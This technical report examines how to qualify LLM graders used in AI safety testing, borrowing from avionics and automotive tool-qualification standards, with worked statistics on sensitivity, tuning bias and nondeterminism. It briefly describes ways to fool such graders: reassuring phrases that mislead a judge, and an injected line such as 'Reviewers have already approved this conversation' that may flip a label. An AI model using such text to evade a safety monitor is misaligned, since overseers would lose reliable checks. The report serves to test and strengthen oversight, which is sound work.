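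Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula can handle this difference. The formula assumes only that the grader catches the same share of harmful conversations, and passes the same share of acceptable ones, in the reference set as in real use. They warn that this assumption may not hold if the length, style or type of the conversations affects the grader.

Data in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a paper about AI agents that store memories of earlier interactions, show how badly the assumption can fail. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and a human annotator both labelled 855 pairs of responses for safety. Each pair had one response produced without stored memories and one produced with them. For the responses without memories, the grader caught 79 of 83 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe ones, a specificity of 95%. For the responses with memories, it caught 175 of 177 unsafe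 ones but wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe ones, a specificity of 83%.

Suppose a developer had measured the grader on the first group and used those figures to correct its results on the second. The grader flagged 34% of the responses with memories. The correction would lower this to 32%, but the human annotator found only 21% unsafe, even though the grader, its instructions and the requests were the same for both groups. Here the error made the system look less safe than it was, which is the safer direction, but in another case it could make the system look safer than it is.

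*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of human labels for several models by default, and says that anyone who does so should justify it. If the example developer's 200 harmful conversations all came from last year's model, they may be more blatant than the new model's failures, and the sensitivity measured on them would then overstate how well the grader catches the new ones. The developer therefore needs at least some failures from the model it is about to release. These may be hard to collect if the new model rarely fails, as the developer hopes.

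Text written to please the grader causes a similar problem. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, had an open model judge whether cryptoasset advertisements followed two British rules. For the requirement to deliver good outcomes for customers, the model's accuracy fell from 74% on ordinary advertisements to 27% on advertisements that broke the rule but included reassuring phrases such as "Client can absorb a total loss". For the other rule, accuracy remained at 92%. Sarkar used only 28 altered advertisements in all and labelled them alone, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a reference set of ordinary advertisements would not have revealed the weakness.

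One remedy is to divide the reference set into groups, such as long and short conversations, or English and Portuguese, and correct each group separately, as Lee and colleagues suggest. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately and reporting how many the model passes. The groups should probably include types of harm, since *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, reports that graders' disagreements vary between them. However, each extra group needs its own labelled failures, so the amount of labelling grows quickly.

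### Tuning a grader on its own test

Developers usually improve a grader by changing its instructions, running it on labelled transcripts, and keeping the version that does best. If they then report its score on the same transcripts, the score will be too high.

Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the prompt on a reference set with 30 harmful conversations. All 20 have a true sensitivity of 60%, so each should catch about 18. By luck some will catch more, and if their errors are independent, the best will typically catch about 23, or 77%. With that sensitivity, the correction formula converts 80 flags to an estimated true rate of 0.91%, so the developer's claim of "below 1%" would appear to hold.

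The solution is to keep two sets of labelled transcripts, one for tuning and one that the developer opens only for the final test. Sarkar did something similar, using 20 advertisements to adjust the methods and the rest to measure them, and recorded the labelling rules with a timestamp before scoring anything. Recording the rules first corresponds to the avionics engineers writing down the expected result for each test file before running the checker. If the grader fails the final test and the developer changes the prompt in response, those transcripts become tuning material and the next test needs new ones. Examples from the final set must also stay out of the grader's instructions. Developers may be tempted to add them, because Calderon and colleagues found that adding four labelled examples to the prompt improved nearly all their models.

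### Documenting the validation

A qualification authority could not detect this kind of tuning from the final score, so the developer has to record it. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a form for this record, with 45 questions on five cards. The cards cover the context of the evaluation, the criteria, the development of the grader, the final setup, and how the developer evaluated the grader itself. The questions include how the developer created the test set, whether the set included hard cases, which models and prompts the developer tried, and why the developer stopped tuning.

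Much of this matches what DO-330 requires of a tool's user. The questions about the criteria and their validation cover similar ground to the operational requirements, and the answers about the model's version, settings and date of access serve as configuration records. The cards also cover the harm a wrong result could cause, which partly makes up for the lack of a design assurance level. But a developer could answer all 45 questions honestly about a useless grader, because the cards set no minimum performance and don't require independent review of the answers.

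The checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* is shorter and more numerical. Its items are the grader's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, whether the reported score is raw or corrected, and which sources of randomness the intervals account for. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) has a checklist for researchers who use LLM judges that would be relevant to the Portuguese conversations. A qualification report for a grader could combine the cards with these figures and the minimums from the operational requirements.

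### York's proposal for safety arguments

*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the safety argument instead of the statistics. It describes an illustrative system that prepares risk assessments for patients before an operation. One model plays the anaesthetist and writes an assessment, others play specialists such as a cardiologist and write their own, and an LLM judge compares the assessments.

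The judge scores the anaesthetist's assessment on five measures: coverage of the specialists' risks (30%), critical items (30%), correctness (20%), order of priorities (10%) and recommended actions (10%). Missing one critical item limits that measure to 0.4, but the assessment could still total up to 82 out of 100, which the system would grade as medium agreement. Clegg and colleagues therefore add a rule that a major omission limits the total to 69 and sends the case to a person.

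A rule about critical items distinguishes a grader that misses only trivial failures from one that misses only fatal ones, even when both catch 85% of failures and so have the same sensitivity. The example requirement for severe conversations has the same purpose, but York's rule applies to each case as it comes up, whereas a reference set gives an average over many.

Clegg and colleagues are sceptical of their own design. They found that the prompt did not spell out the judge's stated coverage formula or define how much to "penalise" an inaccuracy. They argue that a safety case needs explicit formulas, traceable evidence, and proof that ordinary software did the arithmetic. Meeting these requirements would make parts of the judge verifiable in the same way as the coding-rule checker, but deciding whether two medical phrases mean the same thing would still depend on the model.

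The hardest problem for Clegg and colleagues is omission. A patient who once received bleomycin, a cancer drug, can suffer fatal lung damage from the high levels of oxygen used in anaesthesia. If both the anaesthetist model and the specialist model miss the drug in the patient's record, their outputs agree and the judge gives a high score. Clegg and colleagues write that the only way to check for omissions so far is to compare the output with the source by hand. They report no error rates because these depend on the model. A hospital that wanted to use such a system would need error rates, and could measure them with a reference set, for example by adding a bleomycin treatment to 200 old patient records and counting how many of the assessments mention it.

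## Graders that give different answers to the same input

A developer who validates a grader on a reference set may run it only once and report one sensitivity figure. Some of the labels could change if the grader ran on the same transcripts the next day. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the avionics standard, ruled out qualifying tools that can give different outputs for the same input.

### What the avionics rules require

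DO-178B allowed applicants to qualify only deterministic tools. In Order 8110.49, its software approval guidelines, the FAA (2003) preferred to judge determinism by whether the user can establish that the tool's output is correct. It called the obvious reading, that the same input must always give exactly the same output, too restrictive in many cases. If the output can vary for a given input, the applicant has to show that every possible variation is correct.

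The order gives the example of a tool in which engineers draw diagrams. The tool stores each diagram in tables, and the sequence of the entries affects the output, but the user can't control that sequence. Nobody could qualify this tool under the strict reading, but under the looser one an applicant could qualify it by showing that the output is correct whatever the sequence. The FAA kept the strict reading for tools that affect the final program in the aircraft. This seems sensible, because engineers test one particular program, and a tool that built a slightly different one each time would undermine those tests.

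According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), DO-178C deleted DO-178B's three subsections on tool qualification, including the one the order cites for determinism, and refers applicants to DO-330 instead. DO-330 keeps the determinism requirement, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software places in the last paragraph of section 2.0. The requirement applies even at TQL-5, which has 14 objectives compared with 76 at TQL-1, according to the Forum's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020).

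An applicant can still argue for the looser reading of determinism but can't cite the current FAA order to support it. The FAA replaced Order 8110.49 with a version that leaves out chapters 5 to 16, including the discussion of determinism in chapter 9.

A grader that explains its labels would need the looser reading, because it may word the explanation differently each time. That variation is harmless if the label stays the same. But unless the policy leaves the case open, a grader that calls a transcript "harmful" on one run and "acceptable" on the next has given at least one wrong label, so it fails even the looser reading.

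### Why the output varies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same text every time.

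AI graders often give different answers to the same input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the problem to the way computers add numbers. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits. If it kept three, it would store 1,230 plus 23.4 as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The result can therefore depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to a 1 followed by 20 zeros and then subtracting the large number gives 0, but subtracting the large number from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

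Thinking Machines Lab argues that generating text with a language model doesn't normally involve any additions whose order depends on which part of the graphics processor finishes first. This contradicts the common assumption that the order changes because the processor's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. The lab ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return exactly the same answers.

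A server almost never receives the same set of requests twice. It processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions and so the last few digits of the results. This matters only when two tokens are almost tied, because then a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the text may change.

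To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Both versions are true, so this difference would be harmless. But if a grader writes out its reasoning before giving a label, a near-tie between possible next tokens anywhere in that reasoning could lead it to a different label. A grader that gives only a label is less likely to change its answer, because at temperature zero its label can change only if the labels are almost tied.

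### Making the output identical

Thinking Machines Lab's solution makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The lab rewrote the three operations in a typical language model that involve long sums. The hardest was attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. The software normally splits this work into as many pieces as it takes to keep the processor busy, so 1,000 earlier tokens might be split into four pieces of 250. The new version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so it always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

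With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, the standard software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The repeatable version took 42 seconds after some improvement, though Thinking Machines Lab had not put much effort into optimising it. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work and described a high-throughput version for SGLang, another program for running language models.

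A developer who runs its own grader can therefore meet even the strict reading of determinism, though this takes more computing time. The developer would also have to keep the hardware and software versions fixed, because a different graphics processor or library version may give different results, according to Thinking Machines Lab. The user of a hosted model can't make these changes and has to rely on the model's maker for repeatability.

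Repeatability also covers only identical input. A grader that always labels a transcript "acceptable" might label it "harmful" if someone reworded a sentence in the grader's instructions without changing the meaning. Running the same prompt repeatedly would never reveal this. Ba and colleagues deliberately changed the conditions, for example by swapping the order in which a judge sees two answers or by using a stricter scoring guide. The order shouldn't affect which answer is better, so any change in the verdict counts against the judge, but a stricter guide may justify a different verdict.

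The method also separates a judge's general leaning towards one answer, the effect of a changed condition on all the judges, and its extra effect on one judge. It didn't require running a judge many times, because it used the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible verdicts. A developer whose grader gives only a label could also use those probabilities if they are accessible. If the probability of "acceptable" were 52%, for example, the developer would know that the label could easily have been different.

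### What voting can and cannot fix

If a grader's labels change from run to run, the developer can run it several times on each transcript and take the majority label. How much this helps depends on why the grader makes mistakes.

The example grader flagged 70 of the 117 harmful conversations, a sensitivity of 60%. Suppose it runs at a temperature above zero, and the 117 fall into three groups. Fifty are blatant, and the grader flags each of them on 98% of runs. It flags each of 27 borderline ones on 70% of runs. The other 40 contain dangerous advice that looks like ordinary help, and it flags each of those on only 5% of runs. If the runs are independent, the expected numbers of flags are:

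| Harmful conversations | Chance of a flag on each run | One run | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 21 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 blatant | 98% | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 27 borderline | 70% | 19 | 23 | 26 |
| 40 disguised | 5% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All 117 | | 70 | 73 | 76 |

Voting removes most of the errors on the borderline conversations, where the grader is usually right. It slightly worsens detection of the disguised ones, because it also removes the occasional correct flag. Even with thousands of runs, the grader would flag only 77 conversations, a sensitivity of 66%. Its errors on the 40 disguised conversations are systematic, so to catch these conversations the developer has to change the grader or have people look for them.

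Voting is a waste of money for a grader that gives only a label. With two possible labels, the majority of thousands of votes would be the more probable label, which a single run at temperature zero gives directly.

The developer could instead flag a conversation if any of five runs flags it. This would catch about 86 of the 117, including 9 of the disguised ones. It could also raise the number of false alarms from 10 to as many as about 50, if the grader makes them at random. Staff read the flagged conversations anyway, so catching more may be worth a few extra hours of reading.

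Voting among different models has the same limit. On MMLU, a benchmark Ba and colleagues used whose questions have objectively correct answers, the majority of 17 models was wrong on about 23% of questions. If the models' errors had been independent, each model would have had to be wrong about 41% of the time to produce that result, which is not much better than a coin toss. More likely, the models tended to fail on the same questions. Seventeen runs of a single model would share even more errors.

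### Whether qualification needs identical output

The strongest reason to require identical output is that a single test then shows how the tool will handle that input every time. A coding-rule checker that has passed a test file will pass it again. A grader that labels a transcript correctly on 90% of runs has a 90% chance of passing a single test on it, so the developer may never discover the 10% error rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a grader mislabels a transcript on fewer than 1% of runs would take about 300 runs without an error.

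Identical output also makes errors easier to manage. The avionics company could document that its checker misses errors in macros and have engineers check those by hand. A developer can't do this with a random error, because nobody knows beforehand which transcripts it will affect.

But a release test consists of new transcripts, which the grader has probably never seen. The developer needs to know how often the grader will be wrong about them, and perfect repeatability doesn't measure that. If the example grader always flagged the blatant and borderline conversations and always missed the disguised ones, it would be deterministic but still miss a third of the failures.

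Random errors also do little damage to the statistics. If the developer measures sensitivity with one run per reference transcript and then runs the grader once on each of the 10,000 conversations, the measured sensitivity already includes the random errors and the correction formula still works. The formula fails if the two procedures differ. Suppose the developer counted a reference transcript as flagged if any of five runs flagged it, but ran the grader only once on each real conversation. It would then use a sensitivity of 86 out of 117 to correct 70 confirmed flags and estimate about 95 harmful conversations, or 0.95%, so the false claim of "below 1%" would appear to hold.

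For a grader that only labels transcripts, a stated error rate that holds across runs should therefore be enough, because it directly measures how often the grader misses a failure. The people the grader replaces also give different answers on different days. An authority that accepted such a rate would be more lenient than the FAA was in 2003, when the FAA wanted every possible output to be correct. But the authority could hardly apply that condition to a grader, since even a perfectly repeatable one is sometimes wrong.

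The case for requiring identical output is stronger when the grader's scores train the model. The FAA kept the strict reading for tools that affect the final program, and a training grader affects the product in a similar way. Small numerical differences can also disrupt training. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems using one program to generate its answers and another to update it, and the two calculated slightly different probabilities. Without a correction for the difference, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the two programs gave identical results. This experiment didn't test graders, but it gives good reason not to assume that small variations in training are harmless.

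### What the test report has to record

The developer should first run the grader at least twice on every reference transcript to measure how often its labels change, and should report the rate separately for harmful and acceptable transcripts. In the example, two runs would disagree on roughly 17 of the 117 harmful conversations, or 15%. If the false alarms are random, they would also disagree on about 20 of the 9,883 acceptable ones. The combined rate over all 10,000 conversations would be only 0.4%, which would make the grader look very stable.

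A qualification report would then need to include:

- the temperature and other sampling settings, and the hardware and software versions if the developer runs the grader itself;
- the number of runs per transcript and the rule for combining them, which must be the same for the reference set and the real test;
- the sensitivity and specificity on each run, as well as the average;
- the share of runs on which the grader flagged each harmful reference transcript, so that a reader can tell random misses from systematic ones;
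- the results with several rewordings of the grader's instructions, which someone wrote before the test and checked for a change of meaning;
- every run that the developer made, including any that it decided not to use.

Without the last item, a developer could repeat the test until the result looked good. With the error rates in the example, the number of flags would typically vary by about four between runs. The lowest of ten runs would have about 73 flags instead of 80, and the corrected failure rate would fall from about 1.2% to about 1.05% with no change in the model.

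The developer also has to keep the grader's original outputs. With most tools, others can reconstruct the work by running the tool again. But if the grader's output varies, a second run may not reproduce the 80 flags behind the safety claim, so the saved outputs are the only record of them.

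## Qualifying a hosted model whose maker discloses little

The developer in the running example wrote its grader's instructions, but it sends each transcript to a hosted model that another company trained. The developer can't inspect the model's training data or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the maker has little reason to produce evidence for someone else's safety case. Avionics companies face a milder form of this problem whenever they buy a tool, and section 11.3 of DO-330 deals with it.

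### How DO-330 splits the work

Section 11.3 covers commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) tools, which vendors develop before they know who will use them. Because a vendor can't start from the user's tool operational requirements (TOR), it writes down what it assumes users will need in a developer-TOR. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1004 Clarification of developer-TOR* (2018) explains that the vendor builds and verifies the tool against this document. Each user then assesses the developer-TOR and writes a final TOR, which includes or refers to the vendor's version, adds any extra requirements, and describes the inputs the tool will receive in the project. The user may write the final TOR long after the tool is built, and it serves only for validation.

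For the coding-rule checker, the vendor's document might cover 95 common C rules, and the avionics company's document would add the macros in the company's own code.

The vendor should also tell users what it left undone. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1016 DO-330/ED-215 Developer* (2018), the vendor's qualification plan may list the objectives it did not meet, the records users can review, and the checks it skipped, for instance because its test machines did not represent the users' machines. The user has to fill these gaps. EASA holds the applicant responsible for producing the data for every applicable objective, even if the vendor refuses to share its records.

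### Going through the objectives for a hosted grader

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a report for the FAA, rewrites DO-330 as a structured argument that identifies what each level requires. It gives 14 objectives at TQL-5, the same number as the Forum: six for the tool's operation, two for configuration management, two for quality assurance and four for dealings with the authority. DO-330 requires a review of whether the operational requirements are complete and verifiable only at TQL-4 and stricter levels, though a sensible user will also do it at TQL-5.

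The table compares AdaCore's split for commercial tools with what is possible for a grader that runs on a hosted model. In the last column, "developer" means the company testing its chatbot, and "maker" means the company that trained the grader's model.

| What DO-330 requires | From level | Who does it under section 11.3 | Who can do it for the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the need for qualification and the level | TQL-5 | User | Developer |
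| Write the operational requirements | TQL-5 | Both | Developer |
| Install the tool in its operational environment | TQL-5 | User | Only with the maker |
| Show that the tool meets the operational requirements | TQL-5 | Vendor | Developer, with a reference set |
| Validate the requirements, and the tool in use (2 objectives) | TQL-5 | User | Developer |
| Identify the exact tool and archive it (2) | TQL-5 | Both | Only with the maker |
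| Check that people followed the plans, and review conformity (2) | TQL-5 | Both | Developer, for its own work |
| Agree the approach with the authority and submit evidence (3) | TQL-5 | User | Developer |
| Analyse known problems | TQL-5 | User | Only with the maker |
| Plan the tool's development and control changes to it | TQL-4 | Both | Maker, from its own records |
| Write requirements for every function of the tool | TQL-4 | Vendor | Nobody |
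| Test the tool against all of those requirements | TQL-4 | Vendor | Nobody |
| Verify the tool's design and source code | TQL-3 | Vendor | Nobody, for the weights |

The developer can meet ten of the 14 TQL-5 objectives alone. These include showing that the tool meets its requirements. Section 11.3 assigns that objective to the vendor, but the developer can meet it by testing the grader as a black box with a reference set.

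The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1041 Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) explains that at TQL-1 and TQL-2 the tool's developers should not write these tests. TQL-5 does not require this separation, but it is still good practice. The engineer who tuned the grader's prompt should not choose the transcripts for its final test.

The other four TQL-5 objectives depend on the maker. The maker has installed the model on its own machines, and the developer sees only a name and a few settings. The developer can record the name, but only the maker knows whether it still refers to the same weights. The developer can't archive the model, so if the maker retires it, nobody outside the company can repeat the work. The developer also needs a list of known problems, which the maker may not publish or even keep. One advantage of hosting is that the developer's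 tests run on the same service that will label the real transcripts.

At TQL-4 the obstacle changes, because some of the evidence doesn't exist. The maker would have to list every function of the tool and show that the ones no user asked for don't harm the outputs that users rely on. A language model can follow instructions in any text it reads, an ability that a grader doesn't need. If a transcript contains the line "Reviewers have already approved this conversation", the model may label the conversation acceptable because of it. The developer can test for this by inserting such lines into 100 harmful reference transcripts and counting how many labels change, but nobody can list all the other abilities that might affect a label.

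DO-330 also lets an applicant qualify only some of a tool's functions, or qualify them at different levels, if a protection mechanism stops the rest from interfering. AdaCore mentions partitioning and switching functions off as possible mechanisms. A language model uses the same weights for every function, so its functions can't be partitioned. This doesn't matter for a grader at TQL-5, because the rule applies only to tools with some function above that level.

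A company that grades with its own model can easily get the maker's records. Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5 as the judge in the audit of Claude Opus 5, so it was both maker and user and could meet all 14 TQL-5 objectives if it kept the right records. It still couldn't reach TQL-4, because it has no complete list of what Mythos 5 can do.

### Qualification kits and system cards

Vendors of conventional tools sell or supply much of the evidence as a qualification kit. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues, 2021) lists what a kit may contain: the tool's functions and technical features, user instructions, error messages, the domain of use, data and control flow, requirements and test reports. Rapita Systems also provides a document on which features and options the evidence covers, and another on the further analysis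 and tests needed to show that the customer is using the tool correctly. MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* applies only to specific versions of the company's tools.

The nearest equivalent for a hosted model is the system card, technical documentation and release notes taken together. The technical documentation comes closest, since it normally covers the model's inputs, size limits and settings. Some makers also publish long documents on how they want their models to behave, which are a little like a developer-TOR. But these documents cover how a model should treat its users, and someone using the model as a grader needs to know how well it judges conversations between others.

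System cards contain many test results, but they serve a different purpose from the tests in a qualification kit, which check the tool on the user's own installation. The cards for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra mostly report how the model itself behaved, such as how often it resisted jailbreaks. A model that resists jailbreaks well can still, as a grader, miss dangerous drug advice in a Portuguese transcript. The maker also could not have tested the whole grader, because it includes the developer's prompt and policy.

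Published scores can also change without the model changing. When OpenAI corrected Astra's health benchmark scores, anyone who had copied the old ones into a qualification report would have had to notice the correction and update the report.

The treatment of known problems differs most. In the Eclipse open-source project's guide to qualifying tools built on its platform, every failed test is traced to the requirement that the tool violates. The tool's maker then looks for a way to detect or avoid the error and passes it to users as a condition of use. For a compiler with a faulty optimisation, the condition might be to stay below a certain optimisation level. If the maker finds no remedy, users should not rely on the affected function. Eclipse puts these conditions in a tool safety manual. Validas' *First Quick Qualification (FQQ)*, a service that produces a first set of qualification documents,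 also includes such a manual.

System cards discuss a model's weaknesses, but a general warning that a model makes mistakes doesn't help the developer decide which transcripts people should review. An entry in a safety manual for graders could read, "Returns no valid label for about 4.5% of responses. Count these as unclear." *SciIntBench* reports that figure for Claude Opus 4.7 as an incidental finding. A developer could assemble an incomplete but useful list of such entries from similar papers and its own tests.

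With little effort, model makers could copy one part of a qualification kit, the vendor's statement of which objectives it did not meet. A maker could write, "We have not tested this model as a grader, we keep each version available for a year, and we do not announce changes to the serving software." This would save every customer some guessing without disclosing anything about training.

### Auditing the process instead of the product

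Two of the four ISO 26262 qualification methods concern how the maker developed the tool. In one of them, evaluation of the development process, an assessor would ask a model maker how it controls versions of its data, reviews changes to its training program, tests new models and handles reported failures. A well-organised maker could probably answer these questions without naming any of its datasets.

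For a grader, though, the assessor would also need to know whether the training data included the reference transcripts. Suppose the developer took 100 of its 200 harmful reference conversations from a public dataset, and the maker had trained the model on them. The grader flags 98 of those 100 but only 72 of the 100 that the developer collected privately. Its measured sensitivity is 85%, but its sensitivity to new conversations is probably about 72%. In the earlier test of 20,000 conversations with 140 confirmed flags, using 72% instead of 85% would raise the corrected failure rate from 0.82% to 0.97%, and its confidence interval would extend well above 1%.

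The developer can protect itself here without the maker's help by using only private transcripts, or at least by reporting results for private and public transcripts separately. But it can't find out who labelled the maker's examples of harmful content or what policy they followed, and it can't easily find out whether the grader and the model under test were trained on the same material.

Even with full disclosure, process evaluation would not be a strong method for qualifying graders. A compiler maker's process connects each requirement to a piece of code and a test, so a good process is evidence that the compiler meets its requirements. A good process for training a general-purpose model shows that the maker was careful, but it is little evidence that the model can tell a nurse's legitimate question from a dangerous one.

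The fourth method, development in accordance with a safety standard, fits worse. The maker would have had to follow the standard from the start, and the standard's requirements for design and code would cover the training program but not what the model learned from the data.

Losing both methods is a smaller setback for the developer than it may seem, because ISO 26262 prefers validation to process evaluation for TCL3 tools at ASIL C and D, and the user can validate a tool without the maker's help. *Tool Management Work Products*, from the open-source automotive software project Eclipse S-CORE, makes validation the required method for the project's tools.

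Under ISO 26262, a car company can qualify a grader at TCL3 even if its training data is undisclosed, but under DO-330 a grader can't be qualified at TQL-4 if its maker discloses little. The automotive rules could therefore accept a grader used to justify cancelling the doctors' review, which avionics rules would treat as a criterion 2 use. But the company would have to validate the grader for that purpose, with reference transcripts about rare drug interactions and unusual patients. Doctors would have to write and label those transcripts, so the company would save less of their time than it hoped.

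### What the alternatives cost

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A developer who builds its grader on one can install it, identify it exactly and keep a copy indefinitely. This satisfies three of the four TQL-5 objectives that depend on the maker and leaves only the analysis of known problems incomplete.

Using an open-weight model doesn't get the developer to TQL-4, because the weights don't disclose the training data and no requirements come with them. Such a model is closer to a compiled program that the user may keep. By contrast, according to Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene achieves IEC 62304 qualification*, the company publishes the source code of Ferrocene, its compiler for the Rust programming language, together with the full qualification documents, which cover automotive use up to ASIL D.

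Computing costs are modest at this scale. A rented server that costs $30 an hour and grades a transcript every two seconds would get through 20,000 transcripts in about 11 hours, for roughly $330. Software that makes the output repeatable might raise that to $540, if the slowdown is similar to the one Thinking Machines Lab measured. Staff time for setting up and securing the server would probably cost more.

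The open model may also be a worse grader. Suppose it flags 150 of the 200 harmful reference conversations, where the hosted model flagged 170. To estimate the failure rate as precisely, the developer would need about 25,500 test conversations instead of 20,000, and staff would spend perhaps two more hours reading flagged ones. The extra work seems worthwhile for a grader the developer can keep. But if the open model flags fewer than the required 95% of severe conversations, a bigger sample can't help, and the developer should stay with the hosted model.

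Another option is a contract that lets an auditor inspect the maker's records in confidence and report to the developer. The auditor could confirm how the maker controls versions, read its internal problem list, and search the training data for the reference transcripts. The maker would have to agree, which it may do for a large customer or a regulator but probably not for a small company. The auditor would have to repeat at least part of the inspection for each new version. The developer would also be relying on a summary, whereas Eclipse's process lets the certification authority review a tool's development records at any time.

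A much smaller contract could cover most of what TQL-5 lacks. The maker would promise that a given model name always refers to the same weights, keep that model available for a fixed period, send customers its list of known problems, and answer yes or no when asked whether it had trained on a particular dataset. The maker could do all of this without revealing how it trained the model.

The last option, which any developer can take without permission, is to claim only the credit that TQL-5 supports. The grader then replaces only human reading of the same transcripts. In the running example, the developer would keep the doctors' two-week review, which takes 400 hours of expensive time across five doctors, but would still avoid most of the 830 hours of reading. This seems the best choice for most developers, preferably with either an open-weight model or the small contract to cover the remaining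 TQL-5 objectives.

None of these options is enough for a grader whose scores train the model, because neither an auditor nor downloaded weights can supply the requirements needed for TQL-4.

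## Model updates and confidence from past use

A developer that has used one hosted grader for several releases without trouble may want to count that record as evidence, especially if the maker supplies little other evidence. ISO 26262 allows this as "increased confidence from use", and DO-330 allows it as "service history" in section 11.4.

### What counts as a record

ISO 26262's conditions for confidence from use include a comparable earlier use, an unchanged specification and a systematic record of malfunctions, so the argument applies only to the version that the record covers.

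For avionics tools, section 11.4 of DO-330 is equivalent to DO-178C's guidance on the service history of flight software. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), written for the FAA, covers the older rules in DO-178B. DO-178B defined service history as an unbroken period in which the software runs in a known environment and its failures are recorded. Whether an authority accepts the record depends on six things: version control, the quality of problem reporting, the software's stability, the relevance of the earlier environment, the actual error rate, and the effect of any modifications.

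Ferrell and Ferrell write that gaining confidence from past use looks simple but has proved extremely problematic in practice, because it is hard to measure past performance and to show that it is relevant. There is also no agreed minimum length of record. A committee working on ground systems for air traffic tried and failed to set one for each level of criticality. The proposals came from the study of software reliability, which some members did not consider a mature field.

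Standards also differ in how much weight they give to a tool's record of past use. In *Qualifying Software Tools According to ISO 26262*, Conrad, Munier and Rauch write that the first edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends tools with increased confidence from use at every safety level, while ISO 26262 gives the method less weight as the TCL and ASIL rise. They also describe the 2004 edition of the MISRA C coding rules, which treats the size of a tool's user base, together with the bugs reported over the last 6 to 12 months, as a sign of stability. A popular hosted model would have a large user base, but few of those users grade transcripts for drug advice, so a lack of bug reports from them is little evidence that the model works for the developer's purpose.

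### Using the record to claim more credit

AdaCore's guide to DO-330, by Pothon, describes how a tool's good service record can justify wider certification credit in avionics. The applicant first qualifies the tool under criterion 3, at TQL-5, keeps the other verification steps, and records what they find. If some of those steps never detect an error, the applicant can propose to drop them. This moves the tool to criterion 2, which requires TQL-4 at DAL A or B. The applicant supports TQL-4 with the TQL-5 qualification and the service history.

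In avionics, a hosted grader might reach TQL-4 only through its record of past use, which would stand in for requirements that the model's maker can't supply. An authority probably wouldn't let a record replace that much.

The reasoning also has a weakness, since a later check will find nothing if there were no errors to catch, whether or not the tool works. If a static analyser and the tests that follow it have never found a division by zero, the programmers may simply have been careful, and the record gives no reason to trust the analyser on the next project. The record would be much stronger if the analyser had found 40 such errors and the tests had found none that it missed.

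The example developer's other check is the doctors' two-week review of medical advice. The developer would keep the review, have the grader label the same answers, and compare the two sets of labels. Suppose that over six releases the doctors judge 6,000 answers and find 30 harmful ones, all of which the grader also flagged. Those 30 successes are evidence about the grader, but they support only a modest claim.

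### Three divided by n

If a tool makes an error with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without an error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n it is:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

3,000 uses without an error show that the error rate is below about 0.1%. For the doctors' record, n is 30, the number of harmful answers, because only a harmful answer gives the grader a chance to miss one. The grader may still be missing up to about 10% of harmful answers. Dividing 3 by all 6,000 answers gives 0.05%, which is an upper bound on how often an answer is both harmful and missed. That figure depends as much on how well the chatbot behaves as on the grader.

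The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed an error. People often notice a compiler's mistakes when a program crashes, but a grader's misses stay in test transcripts that nobody has a reason to open. Users may complain about similar answers after release, but a complaint would count against the grader's record only if staff traced it back to the grader.

Suppose the developer uses the original example grader, which misses 47 of the 117 harmful conversations in every 10,000, for four releases. Over 40,000 uses, it misses about 188 harmful conversations, or 0.47%. If staff never come across a miss, the record appears to show 40,000 uses without one, which gives an upper bound of 0.0075% on misses per use. The actual rate is more than 60 times that bound.

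If people notice only a fraction d of the errors, the bound becomes 3 / (n × d). If they notice one error in 200, d is 0.005 and the bound for 40,000 uses rises to 1.5%, which is too high to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If nobody looks at the transcripts that the grader passes, d is close to zero and past use gives no useful bound.

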